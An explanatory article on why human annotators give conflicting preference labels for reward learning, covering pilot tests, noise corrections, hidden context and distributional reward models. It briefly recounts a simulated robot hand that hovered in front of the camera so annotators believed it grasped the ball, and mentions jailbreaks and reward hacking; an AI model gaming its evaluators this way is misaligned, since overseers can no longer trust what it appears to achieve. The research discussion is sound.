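Small pilots also give imprecise figures. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but someone who repeats 18 of 20 answers could have a true consistency of about 68 to 99 per cent. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful annotators. Pooling 160 repeats from all eight annotators would narrow the range to about 85 to 95 per cent, provided that they are all similarly consistent.

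Cycles help to identify one more problem. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so someone who guesses will produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. Someone who has a settled ranking but slips on 5 per cent of comparisons will do so in only about 5 per cent. An annotator can also produce cycles without slipping at all. Suppose she always picks the clip that leaves Blue ahead on more of these features:

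| Clip | Blue's farms | Blue's soldiers | Turns before Red can reach Blue's town |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Clip A beats B on farms and soldiers, B beats C on farms and safety, and C beats A on soldiers and safety. A labeler who picks the clip that wins on more features will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she gives those answers every week, her retest consistency will be perfect. The instructions need to explain how to combine the features, since counting them can't produce a ranking.

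### Rewriting the criterion and measuring again

The gap between retest consistency and agreement shows that annotators differ, but it doesn't show whether they read the question differently or have different values. To find out, the designers can state the criterion more precisely and run the pilot again. If agreement rises from 72 per cent towards 90, ambiguity caused most of the gap. If it doesn't rise, the annotators probably disagree about what is good.

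It makes sense to use new pairs and new annotators for the second round, and to give half of the annotators the old wording. Otherwise, practice could raise agreement, and the designers could wrongly attribute the gain to the new wording. They should also remeasure retest consistency, since a clearer question may make each annotator's answers more stable.

Either result can be misleading. Agreement may stay low because the new wording addressed the wrong ambiguity, or rise because the wording settled a question of values, as a rule setting a fixed minimum distance from the sheep would.

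Interviews help here because consistency tests cannot detect a reading that someone applies the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive and actionable, respectively. Each might give the same answers when asked again. *Helpful or Safe?* shows the same problem with reward models, which normally give the same text the same score every time. Two general-purpose models matched the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between language-model responses, on 73.0 and 74.6 per cent of 500 pairs, while a model that scored safety matched them on only 45.2 per cent.

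If an interview reveals two readings, the designers can check whether these caused the conflict by having each annotator answer the disputed pairs under both readings. Interviews aren't conclusive, though, because people may make up a tidy reason for a choice they made by instinct. Their explanation is more credible if it also predicts their answers on pairs they haven't discussed.

### Inconsistent ratings in existing datasets

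Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored responses from language models, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful requests to a language model were. Both datasets used scales of about 100 points. The researchers used software to find similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within each annotator's scores.

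By this measure, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent. These rates depend heavily on which pairs count as similar, and a wider pool of about 44,000 PRISM pairs gives a rate of 55 per cent. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, so annotators may have had a reason to change their score in about half of them.

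The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. The researchers thought four of the pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. In one, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. Among the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29 per cent of the scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17 per cent by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Large differences were also less common for one harmless pair, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, where only 5 per cent of the scores differed by more than 30 points.

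The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator had scored exactly the same prompt and response, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted them by probable cause:

| Probable cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 (57%) | One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
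| Confusion about the task, or inattention | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 (2%) | A response that agreed with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The 57 per cent is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings in PRISM. The classification also relies on the researchers' judgment. They put a case in the first group largely because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about it, and all 18 greetings and similar exchanges went there. They acknowledge that other people might sort borderline cases differently and that they couldn't observe what the annotators were thinking. An annotator who misread the scale, or whose idea of an ordinary score had drifted, could also have given "Hello" a 10 and later a 100.

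### Whether inconsistency changes the result

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether it matters who is inconsistent. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of her scores}}$$

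A low ratio means that an annotator gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Annotators with lower ratios rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than annotators with higher ratios did. Removing the annotators with high ratios changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

However, the ratio doesn't measure whether an annotator would give the same scores again. A theme contains both mild and serious requests, so an annotator who carefully scores five privacy prompts from 20 to 80 gets a higher ratio than one who gives all five a 90, even though the first might repeat every score exactly a week later. Filtering by this ratio may therefore remove people who make fine distinctions along with people who answer erratically, and the remaining panel may be stricter but no more reliable.

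Some verdicts would also change with any new selection of annotators. In a simulation with panels of five, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels included only annotators with low ratios, and on 11 when they included only annotators with high ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators produces a better reward model.

The annotators' backgrounds, including age, education and politics, barely predicted their ratios. The variance between themes was more than four times the variance between annotators. A pilot should therefore look for themes that cause problems before it examines individual annotators.

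### Doubts about testing

Ghafouri and colleagues report that these inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on the wording and type of content. A few careless annotators are therefore unlikely to cause the whole problem, and removing them probably wouldn't be enough to fix it. Inattention might still contribute, because even a careful person's mind can wander when she has to score a greeting.

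Others may object to the cost. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, five annotators give 2,000 ratings each at 50 cents per rating, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5 per cent of the items adds 500 ratings, or $250. For an important dataset, adding repeats, reworded items and interviews could roughly double the budget. Repeats alone can identify erratic annotators but can't detect when annotators interpret the same item differently, so a project with little money would do well to combine a few repeats with a few interviews. Nobody knows how much testing is enough, which Ghafouri and colleagues call a key open question.

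Another option is to leave the answers as they are and use an algorithm with a better model of noise, such as one that estimates each annotator's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues give two arguments against relying on this. First, inconsistency in PluriHarms was associated with lenient scores, so it wouldn't average out. This is the weaker argument because it depends on the inconsistency ratio. Second, people without an opinion, people who misunderstood the task and people with a settled minority view need different treatment. A noise model may give all three low weight, whereas a pilot can fix the misunderstanding before full-scale labeling begins.

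### How much agreement to expect

The target for agreement depends on the task. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them chose the same report 71.4 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.41 to 0.43, almost the same as in the example with 100 pairs. All three agreed on 57.8 per cent of pairs.

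Much higher agreement was unlikely, because the researchers had removed the weak reports and kept the two best for each question before the experts saw them, so most choices were probably close. Agreement also varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

Lv and colleagues found that one expert agrees with another 71.4 per cent of the time, and they call this a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels. Their own model, which writes a rubric for each question, predicted the experts' majority choice 65.7 per cent of the time, and they attribute most of the remaining error to pairs that are truly ambiguous. But a model can agree with the majority of three experts more often than one expert agrees with another. Suppose that on every pair, each expert has an 83 per cent chance of choosing the report that most experts would prefer. Two experts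 then agree about 71 per cent of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular report matches the majority 92 per cent of the time. The upper bound is as low as 71.4 per cent only if experts always agree on some pairs and choose at random on all the others. The real upper bound is probably between these two figures.

A clearer specification might also raise agreement between the experts. They had to choose the report they preferred overall, taking into account its usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question. If one expert cares most about completeness and another about coherence, they'll disagree even when neither has any doubt. Retest figures would show how much of the disagreement comes from such differences. A new criterion for combining the four qualities would probably raise agreement only a little if the experts repeated about 71 per cent of their own choices,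 but it could raise it a lot if they repeated 90 per cent.

### Which disagreements to repair

Designers also have to decide whether they want annotators to agree. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, providing independent evidence about some fact, and having the authority to decide. In the first role, an annotator who departs from the designers' view has made a mistake, which better instructions can correct. Experts who estimate Blue's chances of winning provide evidence, so the designers should clarify the question without pushing the experts towards one answer. If annotators have authority over how close a vehicle may come to a sheep, their disagreement is part of the result.

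Some projects are designed to capture disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one in which more than 3,600 people in five countries were instructed to give their own opinions instead of applying an external rubric. A pilot would still be useful, because people can only give their own opinion about a response if they know which aspect of it to judge.

D'Alonzo and colleagues criticise current projects for telling annotators in advance what counts as good and then filtering out or merging the remaining disagreement. They argue that the resulting data reflect a narrow set of norms that outsiders can't easily examine. A designer who rewrites a criterion after every pilot until everyone agrees could accidentally narrow the norms in the same way. Keeping each version of the instructions, with its agreement and retest figures, would at least let others see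 which disagreements the rewriting removed.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They identify five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossible tasks, subjectivity and the identity of the annotators. These can look the same in the finished labels but often need different repairs. The pilot's results suggest where to start:

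| Symptom in the pilot | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator contradicts herself even on easy pairs | Carelessness, fatigue or a confusing screen | Shorten the sessions, fix the screen, and retrain or replace her if this doesn't help |
| Annotators contradict themselves mainly on trivial or very similar items | They have no opinion | Offer "no preference", or drop these items |
| Annotators contradict themselves on complex items but become steadier with more time | The judgment is too difficult | Allow more time, show what happens next or split the question |
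| Answers change when the clips swap sides or the wording changes | Annotators react to the presentation | Randomise the sides and have annotators name the feature that decided their choice |
| Annotators produce more cycles than their slips explain | They change criteria from pair to pair, or count features | Explain how to combine the features |
| Annotators repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, and a more exact criterion brings them together | Ambiguity | Keep the new criterion, after checking that it doesn't settle a question of values |
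| Annotators repeat their own answers, describe the same reading in interviews and still disagree | Different values, or different knowledge of the task | Train annotators where knowledge is missing; record a disagreement about values or settle it openly |
| Annotators agree with each other more than with their own earlier answers | Their standards changed between sessions | Show the same reference clips at the start of each session |
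| Annotators agree but get items with known answers wrong | They share a misreading, or the criterion is wrong | Correct the criterion and test it against an independent standard |

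## Working around the ambiguity that remains

Some questions stay unclear even after a pilot. The annotators behind an old dataset may have left, the budget may not cover a second round, or nobody may have found a wording that works, as with questions about the change in expected return in games with chance. Designers can then keep the question and change how the algorithm treats the answers. Every such method relies on an assumption about why answers conflict and fails when that assumption is wrong.

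### Random slips

The simplest assumption is that annotators sometimes press a key at random. If this happens 10 per cent of the time, half of the random answers go to each clip. An annotator who would choose a clip with probability *P* when paying attention then chooses it with probability

$$0.9P+0.1\times 0.5=0.9P+0.05$$

Christiano and colleagues built this formula into their reward model. Suppose the model predicts an eight-point lead for one clip and the annotator picks the other by mistake. Without the correction, her answer has a predicted probability of 0.03 per cent and adds 8.0 to the cross-entropy loss, so training will distort the reward function to fit it. With the correction, the probability is 5 per cent and the loss is 3.0. Her answer's effect on the predicted lead shrinks even more, to less than a hundredth of what it was, so the mistake barely changes the reward function.

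Random slips make a majority smaller but never reverse it. If 10 per cent of answers are random, the share of annotators who prefer a response changes from *P* to 0.9*P* + 0.05, which is above one half exactly when *P* is. More labels therefore solve the problem. If slips reverse a share ε of the labels, a project needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels for the same precision. Ten per cent random answers reverse 5 per cent of labels, so the project needs 23 per cent more labels. It needs nearly three times as many if 20 per cent are reversed, and 25 times as many if 40 per cent are.

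Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has a similar correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{as labelled}}-\varepsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the ordinary loss on a pair is 0.31 with the correct label and 1.31 with the wrong one, and ε is 20 per cent. The corrected loss is −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a wrong one. The average over four correct labels and one wrong one is 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label. At ε = 50 per cent, the labels contain no information and the correction's denominator is zero.

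The correction works only if ε is about right. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 per cent. *PORT* (2026) cites studies that found labelling errors in 20 to 40 per cent of commonly used preference data, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39 per cent for Anthropic's HH dataset. An error rate makes sense only if every pair has a correct answer. But the HH annotators used their own intuitions about "helpful" and "harmless", so some of the labels counted as errors probably came from annotators who chose carefully but interpreted the question differently.

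### Filtering and weighting labels

A single error rate is also unrealistic because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. *CleanRM* (2026), which deals with ratings of single responses, gives each response two error rates, one for being marked bad if it is good and one for being marked good if it is bad. It shows that where the error rate is high, ordinary training makes the reward model memorise the wrong feedback, so the method adds a few clean labels. But when a question is ambiguous, a label is clean under only one reading, so whoever supplies the clean labels chooses that reading for everyone.

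Other methods reduce the influence of doubtful labels. Label smoothing treats each label as slightly uncertain, for example as 90 per cent likely to be correct instead of 100. Filtering drops suspicious pairs, and a related method caps the weight of outliers. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) trains a second network to weight the pairs. When the researchers reversed 20 or 30 per cent of labels at random, the network gave correct and reversed labels clearly different weights. At 40 per cent, the weights overlapped more.

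Randomly reversing preference labels is an easy test for a reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls random reversals a standard protocol and uses them to represent feedback that is "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". They imitate noise well enough, but an annotator with a different interpretation departs from the designers' on the same kinds of pairs every time, and a reward model can learn that pattern as easily as the intended one.

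Reward models can tolerate a lot of random noise in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with a quarter of its labels randomised scored 80 per cent on RewardBench, a test of reward models on which guessing scores 50. With three-quarters randomised, the score was 72 per cent. Systematic shifts in the ratings made almost no difference, but they simulate an annotator with a miscalibrated scale rather than one who judges a different quantity.

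*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) comes closer to simulating a difference in interpretation. It uses five kinds of simulated error from B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark. One, myopia, gives more weight to later steps in a clip. If each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the next, the first step of a ten-step clip counts for 39 per cent as much as the last. A myopic annotator therefore consistently favours clips that end well. Together, the five errors substantially changed the learned reward models, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of myopia.

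Averaging several reward models doesn't remove this kind of error either. Christiano and colleagues usually trained three models, each on a different random sample of the labels, and averaged their predictions. This reduces errors caused by having too few labels. But all three models learn from the same annotators, so with enough labels their predictions will agree even on a pair that the annotators are split on.

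Annotators who consistently follow a minority reading get a lower reliability coefficient β. Suppose every annotator mislabels 5 per cent of pairs by accident, and two readings give opposite answers on 30 per cent. An annotator with the minority reading would match the majority reading on only 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 5 = 68 per cent of pairs. She would still repeat about 90 per cent of her own answers if asked again, so retest consistency is a better measure of her reliability. But the algorithm would then have two groups of reliable annotators who contradict each other.

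Removing annotators altogether can also shift the majority verdict, as it did in PluriHarms.

### A trainer who isn't sure

An early attempt to model uncertainty dealt with people who train an agent by praising or criticising its actions. Earlier algorithms assumed that trainers praise only the best action. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, assumed instead that praise becomes less likely as the action *a* moves away from the trainer's preferred action λ:

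$$P(\text{praise})=\mu\,e^{-(a-\lambda)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here μ is the chance of praise for the preferred action, and σ measures how tolerant the trainer is. With μ = 0.9 and σ = 1, she praises her preferred action 90 per cent of the time, an action one step away 55 per cent and an action two steps away 12 per cent. She is more likely to criticise actions further from the preferred one, and otherwise she stays silent. The algorithm alternates between finding the preferred actions that best explain the feedback so far, averaging over possible values of μ, and adjusting σ to fit.

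Forty people used the algorithm to train a virtual dog to catch rats. The rats' positions varied at random, so a poor choice sometimes succeeded and a good one sometimes failed. The dog learned faster and ended up closer to the best behaviour than with two older algorithms. In a second experiment, 40 students taught a lamp their preferred brightness for reading, watching videos and talking. They needed an average of 6.0 steps per situation, compared with 8.2 and 14.7 with the older algorithms and 7.9 when they set the brightness themselves. Students who set it themselves tended to overshoot, for example by changing the lamp from too bright to very dark.

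The model suits one person who has a preference but can't locate it precisely. It assumes that each state has a single preferred action and that actions lie on a scale. If half of a household wants brightness level 2 and the other half wants level 8, a curve with one peak can't represent both.

### Why more labels don't settle a split

Suppose that, in the earlier choice between the detour for coins and the direct route, 60 per cent of annotators judge outcomes and always choose the detour, while 40 per cent judge decisions and always choose the direct route. The designers can estimate the detour's share to within about 10 percentage points after 100 labels and to within one point after 10,000, but the extra labels don't change the 60–40 split.

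The Bradley-Terry formula turns this share into a difference in reward:

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=0.41$$

The detour is 2 points better when judged by outcomes and 4 points worse when judged by decisions. The 0.41-point difference in its favour matches no annotator's view and depends on who happened to take part. If 45 per cent of the next group judge by outcomes, the difference becomes −0.20 and the agent learns to take the direct route, although no annotator has changed her mind.

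Correcting for noise makes this worse. An algorithm that treats the minority's answers as slips and sets ε at 40 per cent will estimate the true share for the detour as

$$\frac{0.6-0.4}{1-2\times0.4}=1$$

The algorithm has now turned a 60/40 split into unanimity.

A formula that suits most people, as regret did in the delivery game, still misinterprets the others. If the data record who gave each answer, an algorithm can sort annotators into groups and learn a reward function for each. This reveals the split, but the designers still have to say which reading they want.

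### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects an annotator's answer but is missing from the reward model's input hidden context. It can be the annotator's identity, her mood, something only she could see, or her reading of the instructions. They proved that standard training on comparisons combines the different contexts in the same way as the Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other options:

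$$\text{Borda}(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

where *n* is the number of options. The reward model ranks options in the order of their Borda counts, provided that it can represent any set of scores and that every pair is equally common in unlimited data.

The consequences can be odd. Add a third clip to the example, in which the vehicle takes the direct route but hits an avoidable roadblock and loses a point:

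| | Detour for coins | Direct route | Direct route with roadblock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score by outcomes (60% of annotators) | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Score by decisions (40% of annotators) | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| Borda count | 60% | 70% | 20% |

All annotators prefer the direct route without the roadblock to the same route with it, and 60 per cent prefer the detour to either. When the data include only the detour and the clear direct route, the reward model ranks the detour first. When the blocked route is added, the model puts the clear route 0.3 points ahead of the detour, even though 60 per cent of annotators still prefer the detour. What the agent learns therefore depends partly on which other clips the software happened to show.

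The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to answer dishonestly. If the outcome judges pretended to prefer the roadblock clip to the direct route, the direct route's count would fall to 40 per cent and the detour would come first again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example shows how the majority's choice can have the lower average utility. A company trains a chatbot to advise school students on university admissions, and asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 per cent of the users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each, while it is worth +20 to each of the other 20 per cent. The average utility of showing it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2, compared with 0 for leaving it out. But 80 per cent of the users answer that they don't want to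 see it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Comparisons can't reveal the problem. If the information were worth only +2 to low-income students, every user would give the same answer as before, but the average would be −0.4 and leaving the information out would be right by this standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. An algorithm can recover the order in some cases, such as when the hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every option.

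Average utility isn't always the right standard either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it can be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. And when annotators read the question differently, the designers usually want one of the readings, not an average.

### What a distribution of scores reveals

Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each response, and predicts that annotators prefer *a* to *b* with probability

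$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large *s* means that hidden context strongly affects how people judge the response. Unlike disagreement between several reward models, this spread needn't disappear as the project collects more labels.

The researchers tested the method on HH, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They measured the share of the variation in scores that the response itself explains:

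$$r^2=\frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means}+\text{average of }s^2}$$

This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected that the combined dataset mixed two questions, even though it had no information about which question each label answered.

They then used the spread to deal with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. For each jailbreak, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one:

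| Reward model trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed score levels, judged by its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same distribution, judged by its lowest 1 per cent | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each answer close to its worst case under the learned distribution, not from learning the distribution alone. An answer that one group of annotators would have hated therefore scored badly even if the other group loved it.

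That rule is the designers' choice. It suits chatbot safety, where a harmful answer is worse than an unhelpful one, but in a game it could produce an agent that never takes a good risk. Designers also can't tell from the distribution alone why it is spread out. Annotators might have read the question differently, wanted different things or found the answer hard to judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that designers look closely at the responses with the widest spread, so the method is a good way to find pairs to discuss in pilot interviews.

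### Modelling what annotators believed

Annotators can also give misleading feedback because they are wrong about what happened. In an early case, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, but the hand sometimes only hovered between the camera and the ball. Annotators who believed it was holding the ball rewarded it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest interpreting the feedback as a judgment of what the annotator believed she saw. If the algorithm takes into account her belief that the hand was grasping the ball, it can infer that she likes grasping and train the robot to do it.

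The earlier work by Lang and colleagues required the annotator's beliefs about entire sequences of states. Lang and Forré describe behaviour by a few features instead, on the grounds that people are more likely to think this way. An annotator's score for an observation *o* is

$$\text{score}(o)=\sum_i \text{belief}_i(o)\times R_i$$

where belief*ᵢ* is how strongly she believes feature *i* is present and *Rᵢ* is how much she likes it. Given her scores and beliefs, the algorithm solves for *R* and then applies it to the features that are really there.

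Suppose an annotator reviewing computer code gives 3 points to a working program and −7 to a working program in which she notices a security hole. The algorithm infers that a security hole is worth −10 points. Given the information that another program contains a hole she missed, it can correct her score from 3 to −7.

If she never notices a security hole, her scores contain no information about how much she dislikes them. The scores are consistent with a value of −10, 0 or +10, so the algorithm might even learn to reward security holes. Her score for one program with an obvious hole would show how much she dislikes them, although she would still miss the hidden ones. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the beliefs behind her scores vary enough to separate the features. If every program she considers insecure also seems badly written to her, her scores can't show which fault she minds,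 unless the designers know something else about her preferences.

This is a theory without experiments, and its assumptions are demanding. The main analysis assumes that the annotator's exact scores are known, and the algorithm has to know which features she considers and when she overlooks them. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of her can be enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large language model, perhaps by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this the most speculative part, because the language model has to miss what the annotator would miss.

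Even a perfect model of a reviewer's beliefs doesn't show how she interpreted the question. If two reviewers both notice a security hole, but one takes "good code" to mean safe code and the other takes it to mean short code, their judgments will imply different values of *R*.

### Letting the result of the game decide

In chess and Go, designers can avoid asking people for the values of states at all. They reward the agent only for the final result, and the algorithm learns the values from play. A common method adjusts the estimated value *V* of a state *s* after each move towards the estimate for the next state *s*′:

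$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[V(s')-V(s)\right]$$

If the agent values a position at 0.2 and the next one at 0.6, a learning rate α of 0.1 raises the first estimate to 0.24. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces *V*(*s*′). Over many games, information about wins and losses travels back to earlier and earlier positions. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without human judgments of positions.

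This removes most of the difficulties annotators have with values. The agent itself plays on, so nobody has to guess whose play to assume. The value of the position with the rook sacrifice starts at about −0.40 and rises towards 0.90 as the agent learns the five moves. The results determine how much material king safety is worth, and the scale doesn't drift from week to week. Estimates can also be precise, with a win rate of 30 per cent accurate to about three percentage points after 1,000 games from one position.

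The 2017 Atari experiments also suggest that a trustworthy score is worth using where one exists. In Space Invaders and Breakout, training directly on the true score worked better than training on comparisons, even when a program made the comparisons from that score. Enduro was an exception, because an agent that explores at random seldom passes a car and so seldom learns that passing earns points. Annotators made up for this by giving credit for partial progress. But the resulting agent did only about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm, so a better learning method might have made the annotators unnecessary.

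Language-model developers call this approach verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs tests on the model's code. Ghafouri and colleagues consider it an open question whether such training will make human preferences less important, but point out that developers still depend on those preferences for safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

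A check can replace human judgment only for the parts of the goal that it covers. Code can pass every test and still contain a security hole that none of the tests covered, and faulty reasoning can lead to a correct final answer. The agent also needs many attempts, which are quick in a simulated game but slow and possibly dangerous with a physical robot. Tasks such as cleaning have no final result to check, so somebody would have to define one, making the same decisions as someone writing a criterion.

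### Choosing between clarifying, modelling and replacing

The cause of the conflicting answers matters most, and a pilot can usually narrow it down:

1. If a program can check the result, and the check covers what the designers care about, replace the judgment. Annotators can still judge whatever the check leaves out, such as an agent's style of play.
2. If annotators slip at random but otherwise agree, leave the question alone and use a noise model with somewhat more labels.
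3. If annotators are consistent but read the question differently, clarify it. A noise model will treat one group as careless, and more labels will only measure the split more precisely.
4. If annotators have no opinion, drop those items or give them less weight, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. A weak preference is different. They accept that if someone chooses one response in 75 per cent of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a slight preference.
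5. If annotators are wrong about what happened, show them more. Model their beliefs only where this isn't possible, and include some cases in which they notice the problem.
6. If annotators want different things, a better question won't make them agree, and an algorithm that combines their answers has a voting rule built into it. The designers should choose that rule deliberately and publish it.

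Clarifying usually costs less than it seems. At Ghafouri and colleagues' example price of 50 cents per rating, 10,000 labels cost $5,000. If 10 per cent of the answers are random, compensating for them adds about $1,150. The strategy-game pilot, with eight annotators giving 160 answers each, would cost $640 plus the interviews. If the pilot reveals a 60/40 split, the project may avoid spending $5,000 on labels that can't show what the designers wanted to know.

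When a dataset already exists, the designers can't change what the annotators read, but they can train a distributional model to find the items with the widest spread and pay for new labels on a few hundred of them under a clearer question. If the new labels mostly match the old majority, the dataset is probably usable. If they don't, correcting for random noise won't fix it.

More ambiguity is acceptable when the stakes are low. If annotators are split over which of two walking styles looks better, the agent can follow the majority with little harm. But when they disagree about whether a vehicle passed too close to a sheep, a small difference in reward is a poor basis for action, because the agent will pursue it as readily as a unanimous preference. Until the designers settle the question, they could score such behaviour according to its worst plausible interpretation or have the agent leave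 the decision to a person.
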